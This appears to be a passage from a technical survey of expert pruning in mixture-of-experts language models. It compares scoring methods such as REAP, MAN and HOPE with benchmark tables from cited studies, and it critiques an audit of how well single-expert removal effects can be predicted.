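The approximation is poor in the example, where it gives both experts a damage of 0.80, but the exact figures are 0.66 for expert 1 and 1.99 for expert 2. It was much better in real models. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models both ways on about half a million tokens of web text and compared the bottom 25% and the bottom 50% of each layer. The overlap between the two lists was mostly around 0.95 or more. The lowest overlap was about 0.85, for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 25%, so around five of the 32 experts chosen in each layer were different.

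The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two active experts and one of them has most of the weight. The four models run six or eight experts per token, so losing one usually changes the others' weights much less. The good overlap may not extend to a model like Mixtral, which runs only two per token.

Even the exact damage measures only the error in the layer's output. As noted earlier, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a case where a larger output error came with better predictions. *FN-Prune* (2026) makes the related objection that expert scores based on usage or output length measure each expert in isolation. It instead scores the change in the normalised stream that the next block reads, which also depends on the rest of the stream.

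### A family of expert scores

The approximate damage has three ingredients: how many tokens use the expert, how large its routing weight is, and how long its output is. Liu and colleagues turn these into a general formula with three settings:

    S_e(b, α, β) = (1 / N_e^b) · Σ_t r_e,t^α · ‖f_e,t‖^β

The sum runs over the N_e tokens routed to the expert. Setting b to 0 gives a total, so experts that run more often score higher. Setting it to 1 gives an average over routed tokens, which removes the effect of frequency. Setting α to 0 removes the routing weight from the measure, and setting β to 0 removes the output.

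Most scores in use are special cases. They differ, for example, in how they compare a common expert, which runs on 50 tokens with a routing weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2, with a rare expert, which runs on 10 tokens with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1.

| Score | b | α | β | Common expert | Rare expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| SEER (total routing weight) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
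| EAN (expert activation norm) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| RCN (routed contribution norm) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| MAN (mean activation norm) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The "activation" in these names is the expert's whole output, not the activation of a neuron. The output's length already reflects how neurons within the expert cancel or reinforce one another. In expert 1, for example, the lengths of the four neurons' writes add up to 5.62, but the output's length is 3.98. None of the scores accounts for cancellation between experts.

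RCN is the approximate damage. REAP divides it by the number of routed tokens, which is why the two measures rank the rare expert differently. REAP and MAN differ only in the routing weight, but they also produce different rankings.

Routing weight alone can be a very poor score. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, multiply the weight by the output length, and then by a third factor for how much the routed experts as a group changed the direction of the residual stream on that token:

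    EASY-EP_e = Σ_t r_e,t · ‖f_e,t‖ · (1 − cos(h_t, h_t + y_t))

Here h is the stream before the routed experts' combined output y is added. The last factor is the same for every expert on a given token, so it doesn't affect which expert ranks highest for that token, but it makes some tokens count more than others in the total.

They used 25 worked examples from each domain to choose which 64 of the 256 experts per layer to keep in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then left out parts of the score:

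| Score | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (all experts kept) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Weight × length × token factor | 72.8 | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| Weight × length | 65.3 | 27.5 | 56.6 |
| Weight × token factor | 70.0 | 19.8 | 61.1 |
| Weight alone | 2.7 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

Combining the weight with either factor prevented the collapse. The last row may slightly understate how well routing weight alone performs, because the same paper's main comparison gives it 15.0 on coding and 46.8 on science with the same number of experts. Routing weight alone did far better in DeepSeek-V3-0324, which isn't a reasoning model. It averaged 37.7 over eight tests there, while the full score averaged 49.2. Dong and colleagues didn't test output length without the routing weight, so their results don't show whether the weight is needed.

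### The case for including the routing weight

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derived REAP from a limit on the error that a removal can cause. When expert q replaces expert e, the layer loses r_e · f_e and gains r′_q · f_q. The replacement had a lower router score, so its new weight can't be larger than r_e, and therefore

    ‖r_e · f_e − r′_q · f_q‖ ≤ r_e · (‖f_e‖ + ‖f_q‖)

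The replacement varies from token to token, so ‖f_q‖ is hard to know in advance. But r_e · ‖f_e‖ is easy to measure, and a small r_e also shrinks the unknown part of the limit. Lasby and colleagues therefore remove the experts with the lowest average r_e · ‖f_e‖.

The limit leaves out the reweighting of the surviving experts, which can cause more error than the swap. When expert 2 is removed in the example, the reweighting causes an error of length 2.39 and the swap one of 0.60. Lasby and colleagues consider the reweighting minor because it rescales the survivors' combined output without changing its direction, but Chen and Yao found that scale can matter a lot. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with four experts per token instead of eight. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.65 points when they scaled the four weights up to add to 1, but by only 0.35 points when the same four experts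 kept smaller weights. Their test is harsher than ordinary pruning, where a replacement expert takes up some of the weight.

Lasby and colleagues chose to average REAP over routed tokens to protect experts that run rarely but contribute a lot when they do. The limit doesn't explain this choice either, because it applies to one token at a time, and adding it up over a dataset would give a score like RCN, in which frequency counts. Averaging is sensible if the calibration text (the text used to compute the scores) contains too few examples of what a rare expert specializes in. If the text is representative, though, a rare expert does matter less to the total.

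REAP works well in practice. Lasby and colleagues used it to score experts on coding text, adding examples of tool use for the two largest models, and then removed half the experts from each layer without retraining.

| Model | Test | Intact | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Coding | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
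| GLM-4.5-Air | Coding | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Multiple choice | 74.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Coding | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | Coding | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 64.3 |

REAP came first in every row, and in the two largest models it lost less than 2 points on coding. Elsewhere, EAN was slightly ahead on mathematics in Qwen3-30B-A3B and on a test of fixing real software bugs in Qwen3-Coder-480B.

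The comparison is strong evidence against using frequency alone, but weaker evidence for the routing weight. EAN lacks the routing weight and also uses a total instead of an average, so REAP's lead over it could come from either difference. MAN is a better comparison because it averages in the same way as REAP and leaves out only the weight.

### The case for leaving it out

Liu and colleagues introduced MAN and MSAN, a version that squares the output lengths. They scored the experts in four models, this time on general web text, removed 25% of them, and tested the pruned models on 16 benchmarks of coding, writing, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The table shows overall averages.

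| Model | Intact | EAN | REAP | MAN | MSAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 39.6 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 44.3 | 20.9 | 18.5 | about 18 | 23.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 65.4 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.4 | 41.1 | 61.9 | 70.7 | 70.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of 4.0 points over the strongest earlier score, using the better of MAN and MSAN for each model. More than half of that average comes from Qwen3, which gained 8.8 points. The other three models gained an average of 2.3 points. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only MSAN beat the strongest earlier score, while MAN did about as well as REAP and worse than EAN.

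Still, leaving out the routing weight didn't noticeably hurt performance in any of the four models, and in Qwen3 it helped a great deal, almost entirely in coding. On one set of coding tests, the intact model scored 87.1, the model pruned with MAN 86.8 and the one pruned with REAP 59.9. The models pruned with Frequency, SEER and EAN all scored close to zero. In writing, the REAP model scored higher than the MAN model, 60.0 to 57.0.

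Leaving the weight out raises one theoretical objection. If a model has a separate learned scale for each expert, doubling an expert's scale and halving its output vectors doesn't change what the model does. This halves MAN but leaves REAP the same, as long as REAP counts the scale as part of the routing weight. Raw activation has the same problem with the up weights. Gemma 4 has such scales, but Chen and Yao found that all 3,840 were about 1 after training, so the objection makes little difference there.

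### Why REAP and MAN disagree

A measure of importance on a single token should include the routing weight, because the layer multiplies each expert's output by that weight before adding it to the total. People disagree about including it when choosing which experts to delete from a model that will later process other text. An expert's average routing weight on web text is a good guide to its importance there, but it can be misleading for code.

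Liu and colleagues scored experts separately on web text, code and mathematics, then compared the three resulting lists of experts to remove. Averaging over routed tokens instead of summing made the lists much more similar. Leaving out the routing weight made them even more similar, so MAN and MSAN, which do both, were the most consistent scores in the family.

This consistency, together with the benchmark results, supports the paper's proposal. Consistency alone wouldn't show that the ranking is right, since a fixed random ranking would also agree with itself perfectly. For general pruning, where the model's future use is unknown, the score should be an average of output lengths without the routing weight. For pruning towards a known task, with matching calibration text, the score should keep the weight and the frequency, because both contain useful information about the task.

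When Liu and colleagues scored the experts on code but still tested on all tasks, MAN or MSAN beat REAP in nine of ten comparisons and lost the tenth by 0.1 points. This supports the general half of the proposal.

The evidence for the task-specific half is more mixed. Liu and colleagues scored experts on code for the coding tests and on mathematics for the mathematics tests, then ranked nine scores in six combinations of model and pruning level. Scores that used all three ingredients as totals (RCN and a squared version of it) had the best average rank in three of the six. REAP, EAN and MAN each ranked first in one of the others, and EAN and MAN ignore the routing weight. They mention the REAP and EAN results but not the MAN result, a narrow first place on ERNIE with half its experts removed.

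A separate study, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), also found that MAN was strong when few experts were removed but lost its advantage at higher removal rates. The study compared MAN with REAP, EAN and frequency in three models, scoring experts on coding text or on records of agents fixing software. Frequency came last in 43 of 54 conditions.

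They attribute failures at high rates to scoring experts one at a time, as every method in the family does. Suppose two experts each have a weighted output of length 0.5 on 100 tokens. If they never run together, removing both adds a squared error of 0.5² on each of 200 tokens, or 50 in total. If they always run together, the error can reach (0.5 + 0.5)² on each of 100 tokens, or 100 in total. Their method, HOPE, records how strongly each pair of experts contributes to the same tokens and searches for the set whose removal adds the least total error. With half the experts removed, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, compared with 2.42 for REAP, the next best. But HOPE uses only the lengths of the outputs, so it overestimates the error from removing two experts whose outputs cancel each other out.

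Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *KEEP*, illustrate how much an expert's importance depends on the text. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they picked the half of the experts with the highest REAP scores on mathematics prompts. Those experts accounted for 93% of the total score on mathematics prompts but only 53% on creative writing, close to the roughly 50% expected from a random half. The figures are rough because each group had only three prompts. To avoid relying on one ranking, they choose a new set of experts for every prompt.

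Other researchers have kept the router's information but used it differently. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that multiplying all its router signals together gave the best pruning results overall, though its default is frequency alone, which is simpler. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, briefly fine-tune the model and remove the experts whose router weight vectors changed least in length. This fits the idea that a task-specific score should come from the task. Removing half of Mixtral's experts this way left 27.5% accuracy on a hard knowledge test, compared with 16.3% for random removal and 44.8% for the intact model. The method did better than REAP's published results on one benchmark and worse on another, so it's not clear which is better.

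### Choosing experts and weighting them

Chen and Yao tested separately how much the router's choice of experts and the weights it assigns them affect perplexity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They always ran eight of the 256 experts in each layer.

| Routing rule | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Increase | Increase on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router's choices and weights | 6.64 | | |
| The router's choices, equal weights | 9.95 | 49.7% | 20.3% |
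| Experts sampled using the router's probabilities | 27.22 | 310% | 135% |
| Random experts | 117.39 | 1,667% | 623% |

Discarding the router's weights did far less damage than discarding its choice of experts. The same was true of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where weighting the chosen experts equally raised perplexity by 34.4% and choosing experts at random raised it by 2,436%.

This helps explain how MAN can do well without the routing weight. MAN averages only over tokens where the router selected the expert, so it still uses the router's choices, which seem to contain most of the information. But a 49.7% increase is large, so the weights clearly matter for what the model computes on a given token. Random experts are also an extreme comparison, because they receive inputs the router would normally send elsewhere. Their outputs may therefore pass misleading information to later layers, which is the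 spoofing problem Li and Janson described.

Equal weights also keep the total at 1, so the test changes only each expert's share. Changing the total can matter more. When Chen and Yao ran six experts and used the router's raw probabilities as weights, without scaling them up to add to 1, perplexity rose by 356%. In this model the top eight probabilities add to only 0.18 on average, so the experts' combined output became far too small.

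In Gemma 4, the same change raised perplexity by just 0.7%. Chen and Yao attribute the difference to Gemma's top probabilities, which have a larger sum (0.30). Another likely reason is the normalisation after Gemma's experts, which would cancel most of any factor shared by all the weights. If so, Gemma's routing weights are mainly useful for comparing experts on the same token. An expert with a larger weight on one token than on another didn't necessarily write more to the stream for that token.

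## Whether expert scores predict the effect of removing an expert

Tests of pruned models measure the combined effect of many deletions, so a good result doesn't show that a score ranked any particular expert correctly. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, checked the rankings more directly by switching off one expert at one token and measuring the damage. Common expert scores didn't reliably predict that damage in any of three models. They concluded that pruning succeeds because the early layers are so redundant that most choices of which experts to remove are harmless. Their measurements are too imprecise and too local to support that conclusion, and experiments on pruned models mostly contradict it.

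### One expert at one token

The three models were OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of its 64 experts per layer, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which runs 4 of 60, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs 6 of 64. The last two also have shared experts, which the audit did not alter. Engmann and colleagues computed four scores for each expert over a whole dataset: how often the router selects it (utilization rate), how large its output vector is (activation norm), its average routing weight when selected, and how much its activation varies (activation standard deviation).

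The researchers chose five layers in each model and tested each score in each layer on 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they zeroed the output of the highest-scoring active expert and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose. Then they restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-scoring active one. For example, if the loss rose by 0.06 without the highest-scoring expert and by 0.01 without the lowest-scoring one, the difference for that position is 0.05. If a score predicts how much removing an expert raises the loss, the average difference should be positive.

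The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 0.1. If they are also normally distributed, the higher-scoring expert would be the more important one at 54% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

Four scores, five layers and three models make 60 combinations. Because so many tests will produce some positive results by luck, Engmann and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and so depends less on a few extreme positions. None of the 60 combinations passed, and every d was below 0.23.

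As a control, they ranked the active experts by their routing weight at the token itself. This ranking passed in one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, with a d of 0.231 and a p-value of 0.0013. They take this as evidence that their method can detect a real relationship. The control can't be used for pruning because a token's routing weights are available only after the model has processed it.

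The table summarises the results for each score across all 15 layers.

| Score | Layers with a positive d | Average d | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization rate | 10 | 0.03 | 0.163 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 | 0.157 |
| Average routing weight | 8 | 0.01 | 0.129 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 | 0.06 | 0.222 |
| Routing weight at the token (control) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.231 |

### What 200 positions can detect

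With 200 positions, the 95% interval around each d is about ±0.14. An observed effect has to reach about 0.22 to pass the corrected t-test, and the true effect would have to be about 0.28 for an 80% chance of passing. The experiment could therefore detect a strong relationship but would usually miss a weak one. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the effects to be zero, and base their argument on the contrast with the control.

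That contrast is slight. The control's best result, 0.231, is barely above the 0.222 for activation standard deviation in Qwen's last layer. The Qwen result also passed the t-test, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01. Both results therefore pass the Wilcoxon test at 0.05 and fail it at the corrected threshold.

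They also describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, as they would be if the scores were useless. That is fair for average routing weight, but activation norm had a positive sign in 14 of 15 layers. If the layers were independent, chance would produce at least 14 positive signs about once in 2,000 tries. The layers probably aren't fully independent, and activation norm is the most consistent of four scores, so this is only weak evidence that experts with longer outputs matter slightly more on a given token.

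More seriously, the audit didn't include an expert's output contribution at the token, which is the routing weight times the length of the expert's output there. The control uses only the weight, and activation norm uses only an average length. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 1 contributes less (0.3) than one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 5 (0.5), but the control ranks it higher. So the results aren't evidence against contribution as a measure of importance.

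Engmann and colleagues recorded this product because it equals the distance the layer's output moves when an expert is zeroed. In an appendix, they averaged it for each of Qwen's 60 routed experts and compared it with what they call relative compensation, a measure of importance at the logits. The correlation was 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the four later layers they tested. In OLMoE, the relationship was strong only in the last layer. These averages don't show what happens on single tokens, but they make contribution an obvious score to audit next.

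The audit also zeroed experts without the rerouting and rescaling that follow a real deletion. *FN-Prune* derives the effect of the rescaling alone. If y is the layer's output and the surviving weights are scaled back up to 1, deleting expert e changes the output by

    r_e / (1 − r_e) · (y − f_e)

Deleting an expert whose output equals y therefore makes no difference, however long that output is, whereas zeroing the expert's output would shorten the layer's output. This may not affect the rankings much in practice, since Liu and colleagues ranked experts by damage to the layer's output and got similar results with and without rerouting.

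### Removing seven of eight active experts

Engmann and colleagues ran a second experiment on OLMoE to explain why pruning works if the scores don't predict the effect of removing an expert. They zeroed between one and seven of the eight active experts, starting with those that had the largest routing weights, at 500 positions in each of six layers. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats.

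| Layer | One expert zeroed | Two zeroed | Four zeroed | Seven zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

A rise in loss of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the correct next token by 8%, and a rise of 0.431 nats lowers it by 35%. Removing seven experts hardly affected most tokens, with a median rise below 0.02 nats in every layer. In the last layer, however, loss rose by more than 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions, which cuts the correct token's probability by a factor of about 14.

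Engmann and colleagues infer that any score will look good if nearly every removal is harmless, so that "the metric and the random baseline are doing the same thing". This follows only if removing experts from every layer and for every token also raises the loss very little, but the experiment changed one layer at one position. If zeroing experts in each untested layer raised the loss by the average for the five earlier ones, and the increases simply added up, zeroing seven of eight experts throughout OLMoE would raise the loss by 1.24 nats and more than triple its perplexity. They ran this experiment only on OLMoE, so attributing the other two models' results to redundancy is an extrapolation.

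In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) intervened on routing in nine models, including OLMoE, and found that the effect depended on how many layers they changed. They had each model judge whether a step in a solution was correct, and replaced its router scores with scores recorded on another solution. At a single layer, this always moved the judgment less than replacing the residual stream did. In three models, replacing the router scores at every layer had at least as large an effect as replacing the residual stream at one layer. The results also support the audit's general warning that a statistic can be informative without being causally important. A simple classifier could detect from the router scores whether a step was correct, but inserting scores from an incorrect step rather than a correct one reliably changed the judgment in only one model.

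Measuring the loss at one position also misses effects on later tokens. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found two experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that matter far more than the rest. Removing both lowered average accuracy on nine tests from 60.3% to 43.9% and accuracy on school mathematics from 37.8% to 9.8%. Removing random experts from the same layers changed the average by 0.1 points.

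These "super experts" produce the massive activations described earlier, mainly on the first token. Later tokens direct much of their attention to that token, and this pattern collapses when the super experts are removed. The audit would have missed them because it covered layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, and the super experts are in layers 3 and 4. Su and colleagues found them by looking for the largest values in each expert's output, in the layers where massive activations form. An observed statistic can predict the damage from removing a few experts extremely well. However, an average over all tokens could easily hide an expert whose output is extreme only on the first token.

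### Whether any choice of experts will do

Removing the same number of experts in different ways directly tests whether scores are interchangeable. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from two models using scores computed mostly on coding text. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that each model solved. The result for random removal is averaged over three draws.

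| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Half, chosen by REAP | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Half, chosen by MAN | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Half, chosen by total routing weight | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Half, chosen at random | 26.8 | 14.2 |

Selecting experts at random ruined both models, so the scores must contain useful information about which experts to keep. The three scores worked about equally well in Qwen, where REAP was best, but their results differed widely in Gemma, where REAP was well behind. With only a quarter of the experts left, the results differed in Qwen too. The model pruned by REAP solved 78.7% of the problems and the one pruned by MAN solved 72.0%, while the one pruned by total routing weight could no longer complete the test.

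Jha's results also raise doubts about using loss to measure damage. One of the randomly pruned Qwen models had a lower perplexity on code than the intact model (4.82 compared with 5.38) but solved only 31.1% of the problems. A perplexity test gives the model the correct text before each token, so its mistakes can't accumulate as they do when it generates text. The audit measured loss the same way.

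Neither of Jha's models was in the audit, but Liu and colleagues pruned chat versions of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They removed a quarter of the experts in each layer by frequency, measured once on web text and once on code. On a set of coding tests, OLMoE scored 34.1% intact, 34.1% when pruned using code and zero when pruned using web text. The corresponding scores for DeepSeek were 54.9%, 29.7% and zero. The number of experts removed and the scoring formula were the same, so the difference between the pruned versions came entirely from which experts were deleted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most choices are harmless.

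Frequency can still be a poor predictor, because removing rarely used experts can hurt performance. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost more than 10% on mathematics tests even when it kept the 75% of experts used most on mathematics problems. This result supports the doubts the audit raised about utilization rate.

The redundancy argument is most convincing when engineers remove few experts and compare sensible scores. *FN-Prune* compared its score with frequency on OLMoE, removing the same number of experts from every layer. With a quarter of the experts removed, its ranking did not improve perplexity over frequency. With half removed, perplexity was 32.5 under its ranking and 49.1 under frequency, compared with 15.4 for the intact model.

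However, removing even a small share of experts can severely damage a model. In a preliminary test in the same paper, removing 48 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, spread evenly over the layers, raised perplexity from 11.8 to 496.9. Removing 48 experts spread unevenly raised it only to 28.0. The paper attributes the difference to how many experts each layer lost. But its method later removed 256 experts evenly with little damage, so which experts were removed probably mattered too.

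### Large effects on single prompts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report much larger effects from removing single experts. They trained small models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert is a single ungated neuron, with one reading vector, a SiLU and one output vector. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

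For a given prompt, one experiment removed the expert with the largest routing weight in each layer, one layer at a time, by setting its weights to zero. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.468, the largest for any of these removals. Averaged over prompts, the divergence was 0.232 for the first layer and 0.162 for layer 6.

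This doesn't contradict the audit. Ternovtsii and Bilak removed only the top-ranked expert in each layer, so their experiment can't show whether removing lower-ranked experts would have had less effect. They also chose prompts to suit particular experts. An expert can have large effects on some prompts and a small average effect, as the worst 5% of positions in OLMoE's last layer show. The tiny experts may also behave differently from experts in large models, which each contain hundreds or thousands of neurons.

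In another test, preventing the router from selecting an expert whose output vector promotes words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7% on relevant prompts. Blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but so few of the 1,024 experts run at once that a random one would rarely have been active. Blocking an expert for numbers and another for linking words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. An expert's output vector can therefore show what the expert would do if it ran, but predicting the effect of removing it also requires knowing whether it runs.

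### From single tokens to a whole model

A score can be nearly useless on single tokens and still be good for pruning, because pruning depends on totals over many tokens. Suppose removing expert X raises the loss by an average of 0.03 nats per token and removing expert Y raises it by 0.01, but the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens. The average difference is then 0.04 standard deviations (d = 0.04), and X is the more important expert on only about 52% of tokens. A sample of 200 tokens would probably not reveal any difference. Over 100,000 tokens, though, removing X adds about 3,000 nats to the total loss and removing Y about 1,000, a gap far larger than chance would produce, so a score that ranks X above Y is right for pruning even though it is wrong on almost half the tokens.

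The audit is especially unsuitable for judging frequency as a score. Suppose removing either expert X or expert Y raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each token where it is active, but X runs on 50,000 tokens and Y on 5,000. Removing X then does ten times as much total damage, so frequency ranks them correctly. Engmann and colleagues compared experts only at tokens where both were active, so this difference in total damage would disappear and d would be zero. They consider a score valid only if it predicts damage at individual tokens, which pruning doesn't require.

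The average effect of removing an expert is hard to measure directly. Jha tried this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 2,000 pairs of runs. One run in each pair disabled a random half of the experts, and the other disabled the remaining half on the same text. An expert's importance was the average loss in the runs without it minus the average loss in the runs with it. When Jha split the data in two, the importance estimates from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.05. Their lists of the top 64 experts in a layer shared an average of 16.7 experts, compared with 16 expected by chance. The measurements were so inconsistent that no score could have predicted them well, and a model pruned with them was unusable.

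Single removals also leave out interactions between experts. HOPE, the pairwise pruning method of Tseng and colleagues, estimates them with a table that has one entry for each pair:

    F_ij = average of (r_i · ‖f_i‖) · (r_j · ‖f_j‖) over tokens where both run

It then looks for the set of experts whose entries have the smallest sum. The entry for an expert paired with itself is close to its squared REAP score, and using only these entries gives nearly the same choices as REAP. In GLM-4.5-Air, the entries for two different experts were on average a third as large as the entries for an expert paired with itself.

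The number of pairs among removed experts grows much faster than the number removed. Removing 13 of a layer's 128 experts involves 78 pairs, while removing 64 involves 2,016. This helps explain why HOPE's lead over REAP was clearest at high removal rates. With half the experts removed, HOPE scored higher than REAP in every comparison on a test of fixing real software, by 2.8 points on average and by up to 6.1.

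HOPE depends on the calibration text at least as much as REAP does. Tseng and colleagues used each method to make two lists of experts to remove, one based on coding exercises and the other on records of agents fixing software. Of the experts on either list, 60% were on both for HOPE and 61% for REAP. HOPE also treats each layer separately, so it can't detect a deletion in one layer that becomes harmful only because of a deletion in another.
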